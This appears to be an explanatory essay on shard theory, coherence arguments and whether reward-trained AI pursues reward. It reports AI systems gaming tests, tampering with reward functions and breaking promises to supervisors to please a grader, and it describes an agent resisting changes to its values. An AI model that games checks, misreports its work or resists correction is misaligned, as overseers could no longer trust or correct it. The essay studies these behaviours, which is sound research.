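# Shard theory's argument from human incoherence against utility-maximizing AI

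## The argument from how human values form

Shard theory is an account of how a learning mind comes to value things. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, developed it in 2022 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a collection of posts, describes a person's values as many learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active in some situations and dormant in others.

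The theory is relevant to AI safety because it conflicts with a common picture of very capable AI, in which the AI has one consistent goal and pursues it everywhere by whatever means work best. Humans are also capable, but they do not obviously behave like that. If the way humans learn explains why, and AI systems learn in a similar way, then the common picture may be wrong.

### Expected utility and coherence

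An expected utility maximizer is an agent that scores outcomes with one fixed function and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Write U(o) for the score of outcome o and P(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to it. The agent picks the action a for which

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

is largest, where the sum runs over all outcomes. If an apple scores 6, a melon 10 and nothing at all 0, the agent takes a sure apple over a coin flip for the melon, because the coin flip is worth only 5.

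John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit such a function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when that chance is low enough. Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are called coherent.

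Why would an AI have coherent preferences? Take an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with an apple, it pays a penny for a cherry, another for a banana and a third for an apple. It now holds what it held before and is three cents poorer. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, a course of action that is worse than some available alternative by everything the agent cares about (strictly, worse in at least one respect and better in none). *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay that goes on to reject the first premise, sets out the general argument in three lines, here in paraphrase:

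1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who make this argument usually add that such an AI will look goal-directed, gather power and resources, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* presents the underlying idea as advice that, whatever you care about, you do best to give it consistent numerical values and maximize the expected sum.

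However, the conclusion can imply almost nothing about how an agent will behave. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to describe any behaviour as expected utility maximization. An agent's policy specifies the action it would take after every possible history h of observations and actions. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets a utility of 1 at every step, and no other policy can get more. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes expected utility, but that is no reason to expect it to seize power to keep twitching.

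The recipe works because the function ranges over histories and so can reward the act itself. The result is no longer trivial if we restrict what the function may reward. *A simple toy coherence theorem* draws the same distinction. If rewards can be chosen freely at every timestep, any policy is optimal for some rewards, but coherence becomes a real constraint when only the final state counts. Shard theorists therefore dispute the claim in its strong sense, that a capable AI will apply one fixed function over outcomes in whatever situation it finds itself. "Outcomes" should be read slightly loosely here because, as Shah notes, a function over snapshots of the world misses things people care about, such as how a result came about. The function may include some of these things, as long as it does more than redescribe the behaviour.

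Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot. But that point rests on empirical facts about how people build agents, not on the mathematics of preference. Shard theory is a hypothesis about such facts. It describes what results when a general learning system trains on rewards, and its main evidence is human beings.

### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner's central post, *The shard theory of human values*, appeared in September 2022 and starts from three assumptions about the brain:

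- Most of the brain's circuits, above all those of the cortex, start out roughly random and learn from scratch. The genome does not wire them in detail.
- The brain does self-supervised learning: it keeps predicting its own inputs, corrects itself when it is wrong, and so builds a model of the world.
- The brain does reinforcement learning. Simple reward circuits, which the genome does specify, fire at things like sugar and strengthen the thoughts and movements that came before.

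The running example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Some juice gets onto the baby's tongue, more or less by accident, and the sugar activates the reward circuitry. Credit assignment, the process that determines which recent computations are strengthened, is crude. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview by another researcher on the programme, suggests that the brain might plausibly strengthen whatever ran during the last 30 seconds and was not already running just before. This rule would also strengthen some pointless jitters, but they fade into tics or disappear because, unlike grabbing at the pouch, they do not reliably bring more sugar.

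So far the baby has learned only, roughly, "when a pouch is in view and in reach, grab it". If the pouch is behind its back, it does nothing. One day the baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. The baby learns to crawl towards a pouch across the room in the same way. Meanwhile, predictive learning has given the baby a model of the world in which pouches go on existing out of sight, and the juice-seeking computations come to draw on that model. The baby can now think about where the juice might be and go there. The original reflex has grown into the juice-shard, a family of connected computations that steer towards juice from many starting points.

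A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and was built by similar past reinforcement events. "Context" here means the inputs that reach the circuit inside the brain or network, not the outside situation, so a memory of juice can activate the juice-shard in a room with no juice in it. The theory explains more complex values in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the post, gives the example of a person whose reward circuits fire when a friend smiles. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke, and over time a friendship-shard forms. According to the theory, these shards steer towards the juice or the friend rather than towards the reward signal, a claim that the next section examines.

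Several shards are usually active at once, but a body can carry out only one plan. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding for plans. When the juice-shard activates, it fires in ways that made juice-getting plans more likely to go ahead in the past, for example by bringing a memory of the kitchen to mind. This counts as a bid for plans in which the world model predicts juice, and perhaps against plans without juice. Bidding is a metaphor, and the theory does not specify how the brain weighs or adds up the bids.

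Most shards are much simpler than the subagents that some theories of mind posit, which are roughly like small people inside the head, each with its own beliefs, goals and ability to plan. A shard may be inactive nearly all the time, and the simplest shards only link a recognizable input to a fixed response. Planning happens in machinery that the shards share and influence. Udell does allow that large shards can become sophisticated enough for the theory of negotiation to describe them well, so shards differ from subagents partly in degree.

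Pope and Turner still expect the bidding to produce coherent plans, because rewards train the whole system towards them. A toddler who took half a step towards the kitchen and half a step towards a parent would get neither juice nor company. They predict inconsistency between contexts, where two situations that differ in ways the person would call irrelevant can activate different shards and lead to choices that no single ranking of outcomes explains.

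### Choices that one function does not fit

Offer someone $500 today or $505 tomorrow, and many people take the $500. Offer the same person $500 in 365 days or $505 in 366 days, and many wait the extra day for the $505. Suppose the person values money less the later it comes, by a constant factor d per day. The first choice requires

500 > 505 · d, so d < 500/505 ≈ 0.990.

The second requires

500 · d³⁶⁵ < 505 · d³⁶⁶, so d > 500/505 ≈ 0.990.

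No constant factor satisfies both. Changing how much the person values money does not help, because the utilities of $500 and $505 replace the dollar amounts in both lines and the contradiction stays. The first answer is also extreme on its own, since anyone who discounted by a factor of 0.990 a day would value a dollar received a year from now at less than three cents.

A defender of expected utility has two replies. The first is that the person may not trust the payer. If any promise of later payment carries a 2% risk of default, whatever the date, then $505 tomorrow is worth about $495, less than $500 now. The two distant payments carry the same risk, so the person prefers the larger one. These choices are coherent. The second reply is to drop the constant discount factor and let value fall steeply over the first day and gently afterwards. This fits both answers on the day the person gives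 them, but the person's preference between the distant payments reverses when the first comes due. Someone who holds a claim to $500 on day 365 will pay a few cents to exchange it for $505 on day 366. On day 365, when the later payment is a day away, the same person will pay a few cents to change back. They end with their original claim minus two fees, so they have followed a dominated strategy of the kind the coherence argument describes.

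Some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket so as not to be tempted. Pope and Turner find this hard to reconcile with an agent that maximizes a function of things like sweetness, health and free time. Walking past sweets would not change such an agent's decision about whether to buy them. On the shard account, seeing sweets activates the sweets-shard far more strongly than thinking about them does, and other shards, active while the person plans the route, steer the person away from the aisle. Udell describes a drinker who avoids bars for weeks and then binges once alcohol is in view. A single function could still fit this behavior if it included a penalty for resisting temptation while sweets are visible. This is a respectable model of self-control, but it writes the context into the function, and a theorist who does the same for every anomaly ends up with Shah's recipe.

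The philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment is a moral example of the same kind. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to pull a child out of a pond in front of them. Far fewer donate the price of the shoes to save a child they will never see, even when they agree that distance makes no moral difference. Shard theory's explanation is that people learned to help when the person in need was nearby and visible, so seeing the child activates circuits that reading a charity's leaflet does not.

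These explanations are loose, as Pope and Turner admit about some of them. They do not claim to have fully explained the $500 case. They also report an experiment on sunk costs, the pull to continue something because of what one has already put into it, in which pigeons' behaviour seems to conflict with their account. Udell adds a puzzle about learning. Adults get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and with no new punishment, although the crude reward circuits that supposedly assign credit should be no better at it than they were in infancy.

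For the argument about AI, whether each explanation is right matters less than whether the behaviour is real and widespread. Choices that depend on context are evidence that humans don't maximize utility in the strong sense, whatever mechanism produces those choices. The mechanism matters in the next step, which extends the argument from humans to machines.

### From humans to AI

*The shard theory of human values* deliberately leaves out what the theory implies for AI, and in the discussion under it the authors told readers that this would come in later posts. An earlier post of theirs, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, supplies the link. Humans, they argue there, are the one known case of general intelligence that grows human-compatible values, so anyone who wants to know how such values can arise should start with how they did arise. No single post lays out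 the whole inference. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Humans are the known examples of general intelligence.
2. Human values are contextual: no one fixed function over outcomes governs a person's choices.
3. They are contextual because of how humans learn during their lives, by prediction and crude reward acting on circuits that start out mostly random.
4. The training of advanced AI is similar in the respects that matter.
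5. So advanced AI that comes out of such training will probably have contextual values too, and need not be an expected utility maximizer in the strong sense.

The conclusion contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that human-level general intelligence does not require a single fixed utility function, since people have that intelligence without one. The stronger claim, a prediction about what AI training will produce, also needs premises 3 and 4. A critic can accept the weaker claim and still hold that engineers will build something different, or that the human pattern does not hold above human ability.

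Premise 1 dates from August 2022, when Udell wrote that humans were the only existing example of generally intelligent agents trained by reinforcement. Even then, one species was a small sample to generalize from.

Premise 4 compares parts of AI training with parts of human learning. An artificial neural network starts from random settings, as the cortex supposedly does. A language model first learns to predict text, which corresponds to the brain's predictive learning, and developers then often train it further with rewards. On AXRP (2023), an interview podcast about AI safety, the host introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on these commonalities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 post, is more cautious, saying that the same account *might* apply because AI developers often use reinforcement learning. Udell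 extends the account to ordinary supervised learning by treating it as the special case of reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs do not affect what it sees next. This applies the theory to more systems, but it also removes the loop in which a baby's grabbing and crawling determine what it learns next, and the juice story depends heavily on that loop.

### Doubts about the human premises

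Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, disputed the assumption that the brain learns its values from scratch. He cited evidence on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, put average heritability at 49% and found that growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. He argued that if genes only set up a few simple reward circuits and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. For some traits it rises instead. The heritability of intelligence, for example, goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

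Turner answers the heritability point by arguing that a trait can be heritable without the genome containing it. Mathematical ability is probably heritable, yet there was little selection pressure to build mathematics into the brain. Genes could instead influence what a person later learns by setting how fast a brain region learns or how its neurons initially connect. This is a good reply to the narrow charge, because heritability measures differences between people, not the mechanism behind them. A heritability of 0.49 is therefore compatible with everyone learning their values. Disgust suggests how inborn and learned elements can mix. The grimace is plausibly inborn, but people learn most of what provokes it from experience.

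The reply leaves a problem for premise 3. If a person's history of rewards builds their values, growing up in the same household should make children's values more alike, but twin studies mostly do not find this effect. A shard theorist can say that siblings have different experiences, or that genes affect what each child finds rewarding and seeks out. Both are possible, but the more genes shape values, by whatever route, the less we can learn from the human case about a network that has no genome. Premise 2 is unaffected, since inherited values can depend on context as much as learned ones.

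One reviewer on LessWrong judged most of shard theory's claims to be at least approximately true, but found almost none of the true ones new. Work on predictive processing (the view that the brain is above all a prediction machine) and models of the mind as many interacting agents had already described them. For example, neuroscientists describe regions of a lamprey's brain as sending competing bids to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through and holds back the rest. Earlier writing on LessWrong described subagents that bid for control and gained influence through reinforcement, including some that acted from habit without planning. This overlap supports Pope and Turner's picture of a divided, contextual mind, because separate lines of work also arrived at it. However, the reviewer found the new claims confused, and singled out two that Premise 3 relies on, Pope and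 Turner's intuitions about reinforcement learning and their thesis that the genome cannot reach the concepts a brain learns.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who published a sympathetic summary and critique in December 2022, raised a more basic problem. The theory does not precisely define a shard, give a procedure for identifying shards from a description of an agent, or specify how much weight each shard carries. Chan could not see how to find shards in a neural network or by introspection, and he urged the theory's authors to produce a formal model and test their claims on small trained networks.

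The lack of a definition makes the human evidence weaker than it looks. Whenever someone chooses differently in two situations, a shard theorist can posit one shard for each, and nothing in the theory so far would rule that out. A co-author, replying to a reader who asked for falsifiable predictions, said that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions. Evidence that the brain does not do reinforcement learning would refute it, and evidence that evolution directly specified most of the mind's parts would leave little for shards to explain. Predictions about individual people are harder to make, because a person's shards should depend on a long history of rewards that nobody recorded, whereas researchers can log every reward and inspect every circuit in an artificial network.

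## Whether training by reward produces an agent that pursues reward

The baby in shard theory's central example ends up wanting juice rather than the brain signal that juice triggers. Many people expected that a sufficiently capable AI trained with a numerical reward would instead want high reward and get it by whatever means work. Such a system would be a simple utility maximizer, with total reward as its utility function. If this is right, the analogy between human and machine learning fails where shard theory relies on it. Turner argued against this expectation in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

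Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. For example, someone who eats pizza gets both the pizza and a reward signal in the brain. A reward optimizer that could have only one would choose the signal. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

### What a reward does to a network

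REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, shows where the reward enters. Suppose a network with parameters θ takes action a in situation s, and reward R follows. The algorithm changes the parameters by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, α is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises the log of this probability fastest. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a reward of zero changes nothing. R scales the change to the network. It need not be one of the network's inputs, and nothing in the formula requires the network to predict it or care about it.

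Turner's example is a robot that learns to put trash in a bin while a human presses a reward button each time it succeeds. At the moment of success, the network is presumably processing trash and bins, so the training strengthens rules like "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Later the robot learns, correctly, that the button causes these updates. Turner argues that this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button. Pressing would make it more inclined to press again, but nothing in its history has made it care about that. One objection is that early in training the robot could have thought "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it", and that the reward would have strengthened this thought. Turner replies that if the room had blue walls, the robot could equally have had a thought about blue walls, and the thought about reward sounds more natural only because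 of the word "reward".

A robot that already cares about trash has a further reason not to press the button if it foresees that pressing will turn it into a button-presser and leave the trash on the floor. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead, which means directly stimulating their own reward circuitry at the expense of everything else they value.

Turner guesses in a footnote that most people, offered pleasure without pizza or pizza without pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. This complicates the human evidence, because that choice is close to the one that defines a reward optimizer. Turner responds that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are probably not the same thing, but admits not knowing how they relate. Turner concludes that intelligent agents trained by reward will have some values about reward, but weaker ones than their values about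 the things that came with it.

In November 2022 Turner also corrected an earlier claim that policy gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, reinforce whatever computations came before the reward. Turner conceded that this is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The button argument still holds, but shard theory's account of which thoughts are strengthened becomes less exact.

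### Whether selection for reward favours reward-seekers

Textbook theorems seem to contradict all this, since they prove that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value V(s) for every state s and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Large rewards spread backwards through the table. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 ten steps away adds about 349 to the value of the present state, so the agent sets off towards it and ignores a reward of 10 close by. If an extremely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, this agent will travel there and take it, whether or not it has ever tried the drug.

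People are not like that, and Turner argues that real AI systems won't be either. The theorems assume a full table of states and consequences, or enough exploration to fill one in. An agent that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent leaves most actions untried, including wireheading. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that it will end up pursuing reward, but it still might, by generalizing from what it knows without ever having tried wireheading.

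A looser argument, which doesn't rely on the theorems, is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes) but produced humans, who mostly want other things. This counterexample shows that the inference is invalid, but not that its conclusion is unlikely for AI. Turner also argues that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

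An equation from evolutionary biology makes this precise. Let z be a trait that some variants have and others lack, and w the factor by which selection multiplies each variant. If variants copy faithfully, the Price equation gives the change in the average of z as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

the covariance of the trait with success, divided by average success. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a task, and that these attempts succeed 80% of the time, against 60% for the others. Overall success is 62%. If training simply copied the successes and discarded the failures, the share of attempts with such reasoning would rise from 10% to 0.08/0.62, about 13%. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often, it would stay at 10%. Thinking about reward spreads only if it helps to get reward, compared with just doing the task.

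*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this reasoning on a toy policy whose reward depends only on the hidden quality of each action. The actions also carry a trait that correlates with quality but doesn't affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation closely tracked these changes. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team reports checking it across several training pipelines and models. Such work makes the dispute more tractable because researchers can measure how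 often a model reasons about reward and how much better it performs when it does.

Whether training produces a reward-seeking agent may also depend on how varied the training is. A robot that only ever collects trash can get all its reward by tracking trash. A model rewarded for solving mazes, writing sonnets and repairing code has no object common to all three to track, and as the tasks multiply, the reward itself may be the only thing left that reliably goes with success. Turner saw this possibility in 2022 and replied that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the various rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one motive that would produce them. That is true, but every task strengthens a strategy that works everywhere, while only mazes strengthen a maze-solving habit. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, works through a mathematical toy model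 in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, however rare reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, enough diversity lets it dominate by the end. A toy model is not a sound basis for forecasting how a real model will behave, but the 2022 argument looks weak here because developers now train on very wide collections of tasks.

### Agents that plan for reward

Some systems optimize reward by construction. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions, and if its predictions include reward, it can search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero works roughly like this. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Turner grants that AIXI is explicitly a reward maximizer but denies that any real training process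 has it as a limit.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly and don't use a learned model of the world to plan. He had originally written that its main lessons probably held in general. The narrower claim still applies to many language models, because developers commonly train them with policy gradient methods. But it has little bearing on a system that searches over predicted rewards, and it fits poorly with the human analogy, since people do plan.

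Turner admits in the essay to having held the view it attacks, even after writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning. Olli Järviniemi makes the same admission in a review of the essay. Turner later described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximization as what such training produces. A reader suggested that the two were talking past each other, since the training procedure does search for a high-reward policy, whatever the resulting policy ends up pursuing. Turner insisted that Bengio had meant the trained policies. However common the mistake was, correcting it only makes reward-seeking an empirical question instead of a matter of definition. Järviniemi, who ranked the essay among the best of its year, later added that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely and compatible with its basic point.

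### Cheating on tests

By 2025, coding models were cheating often enough that people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner answered that December that "reward hacking", the usual name for the behaviour, covers two things. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to score well on a task, such as hardcoding test answers instead of writing the program. Reward optimization is acting to increase the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the reward function so it always returns the largest possible number. Turner held that nearly everything observed was specification gaming, which the 2022 essay had made no prediction about.

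The distinction is sound but hard to apply by observing behavior, because a model might hardcode test answers for either reason. Turner accepts this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

As evidence, Turner cited a 2024 Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which led a Claude model through increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that tampering was rare in that model, but much weaker evidence about whether the model chose its ordinary actions to get reward.

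Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments from 2022, which held that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, before it knew that reward existed. This is plausible for a baby, who comes to love people and food long before learning any neuroscience. But a language model is trained on text about reward, reinforcement learning and misbehaving AI before its first reinforcement update, so it can already have thoughts about reward for reinforcement to strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may conform to the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward. The withdrawal also weakens shard theory's analogy between babies and language models, because the analogy needs them to be alike in this respect.

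Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and has set out what would count as being wrong. A published result would have to show a trained system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
2. The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
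3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

### What trained networks pursue

The clearest cases of agents pursuing something that merely accompanied reward come from small networks. In one well-known example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. In 2023 Turner and several co-authors studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by editing these they could partly steer it to places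 they chose. Turner cites the study as evidence that one network can hold several goals, each active in some situations, as shard theory predicts. It is a fair example, but this network had no exposure to the concept of reward, so it could not have pursued reward as such. It is also not yet clear in general which accompaniment of reward an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features were a driving factor.

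For language models the best evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The difficulty they faced is that a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So they changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one coding style and the users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described who likes what and never showed an AI acting on it. If f is a style, such as single quotation marks, the measure is

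rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite,

with the rival party always on the other side. The rival is there because a model told only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and go along for their sake.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the pull towards the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other.

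A further test was about honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
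|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. A second honesty test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader on a single style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

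All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and other models may differ. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. This could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that Olmo did not learn what the documents were meant to teach it. The second explanation is possible because Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous.

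The o3 result seems to only partly meet the first condition for proving Turner wrong. The 87% figure is poor evidence because breaking the promise both finished the task and pleased the grader. The 9% figure is better evidence, because when the model believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of cases and left the task unfinished. But the documents seem to have made honesty more salient in general, which could account for part of this, and two honesty tests are hardly "diverse tasks". The study also includes a transcript in which a user asks for a random odd number, stray metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint answers 4. In that case the model chose reward over the task, though the researchers picked the transcript by hand.

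The second condition is largely met. The o3 run was a production run, and the added documents gave the model beliefs about the grader but contained no instruction to maximize reward. The third condition is not met, because writing single quotation marks or breaking a promise is an attempt to earn a good score, not to alter how the scoring works. Redwood's two models come closer to meeting it, since they learned to edit the test files that decided their reward, but their training was set up to produce cheating, so it is doubtful whether it counts as standard.

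So Turner's prediction stands, although the third condition makes it too hard to refute. Turner counts choosing ordinary actions because they maximize reward as reward optimization, even without tampering, but said this wasn't tested because nobody knew how to establish an AI's motives reliably. Højmark and colleagues now have a method that partly does this. It can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. But it shows that one production run made a model's honesty depend heavily on what the model believed its grader wanted, which few readers of the 2022 essay would have expected.

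None of this settles whether such a model is a utility maximizer. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and suggest that the same model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on a sense of what satisfies users in ordinary chat. Reward-seeking of that sort would be a contextual influence like any other shard. But an agent that doesn't pursue reward may still maximize something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, but stresses that it is far from certain any of them will arise. A robot that valued only the amount of trash in bins, in every situation, would be an expected utility maximizer in the strong sense and would not value reward. Pope remarked about Turner's example that the robot would probably still want control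 of the button, to stop anyone from changing what it values.

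## Turner's case against agents that search for the highest-rated plan

Much theoretical work on AI safety assumes an agent that scores every plan by one fixed rule and carries out the one with the highest score, like the robot that values only trash in bins. Researchers then ask which rule to give the agent. In three linked essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Turner argued that this is the wrong question, because almost any rule we could write down will fail when an agent searches hard for the plan that scores highest on it.

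### Argmax planning and grader-optimization

Suppose we want an AI to make diamonds. A plan p is a sequence of actions, and an evaluation rule G(p) gives each plan a score, such as the number of diamonds the AI predicts it will produce. Argmax planning means considering all possible plans and executing

p* = argmax over p of G(p),

the plan with the highest score. If G is expected utility, this is expected utility maximization applied to whole courses of action. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so no real machine can do it. Theorists use it as an idealization, and AIXI is the standard example.

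A grader-optimizer is an agent motivated mainly or only by the score that an evaluator gives its plans, and not by what the score stands for. The evaluator can be hypothetical. Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) gives the example of scoring a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking about it for a while. A grader-optimizer therefore need not tamper with any physical reward mechanism. Grading an agent during training does not necessarily make it a grader-optimizer, just as rewarding an agent does not necessarily make it care about reward.

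Neither term covers ordinary choosing. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is evaluating plans, but they compare only those five, and they want to have fun. They would be a grader-optimizer if their only goal in life were to find and execute the plan they would rate as most fun. They would then happily accept a plan that was no fun but fooled them into rating it highly.

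Some rules are also safe to maximize, such as one that gives 1 to a single exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this counterexample and narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to design a real-world argmax planner to find a plan that its designers could not have specified themselves but that does what they wanted, even if they only wanted it to pick five flowers.

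### The two children

In Turner's main illustration, a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school can choose what he cares about. Turner calls the son "value-child" if she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and "evaluation-child" if she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

At first the two boys behave alike. Evaluation-child imagines how his mother would rate each plan he can think of and picks the best, which is usually to study. As he comes to understand her better, he learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher and would unconsciously rate plans a little higher if they put him near the teacher. He works a bit less and spends more time around the gym. When he is far more intelligent, he works out her whole procedure for judging plans. He finds that his model of her gives a rating of ten million, instead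 of the usual eight or nine, to a plan of writing certain strange scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees, so he carries it out. His mother succeeded in giving him the motivation she chose, but it no longer has anything to do with school.

Value-child also becomes more intelligent, but the scribbles don't interest him because they involve no hard work. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* describes his first morning at school. When his friends talk about the video game Fortnite, he predicts that this will make him daydream in maths, so he walks off to ask someone about the homework. He predicts and compares, but a high rating is a by-product of his planning, not its purpose. He can still make terrible mistakes. One correspondent suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking.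 Turner agreed that this might happen, but replied that value-child at least isn't searching for such errors.

### How much a wide search costs

When an agent picks the option with the highest score, that score is likely to be too high, and more so the more options there are. This is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and each score has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winner's score is too high by about 0.85 with 3 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million. The overestimate grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln n) for n plans, and would be only about 21 even with 10¹⁰⁰ plans.

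This does no harm here, because the winner is as good as any other plan. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, then on average half of the winner's score reflects its true value, which rises from about 0.6 with 3 plans to 3.4 with a million. An agent facing ordinary noise will choose plans that turn out worse than their scores, but it still does better by searching more.

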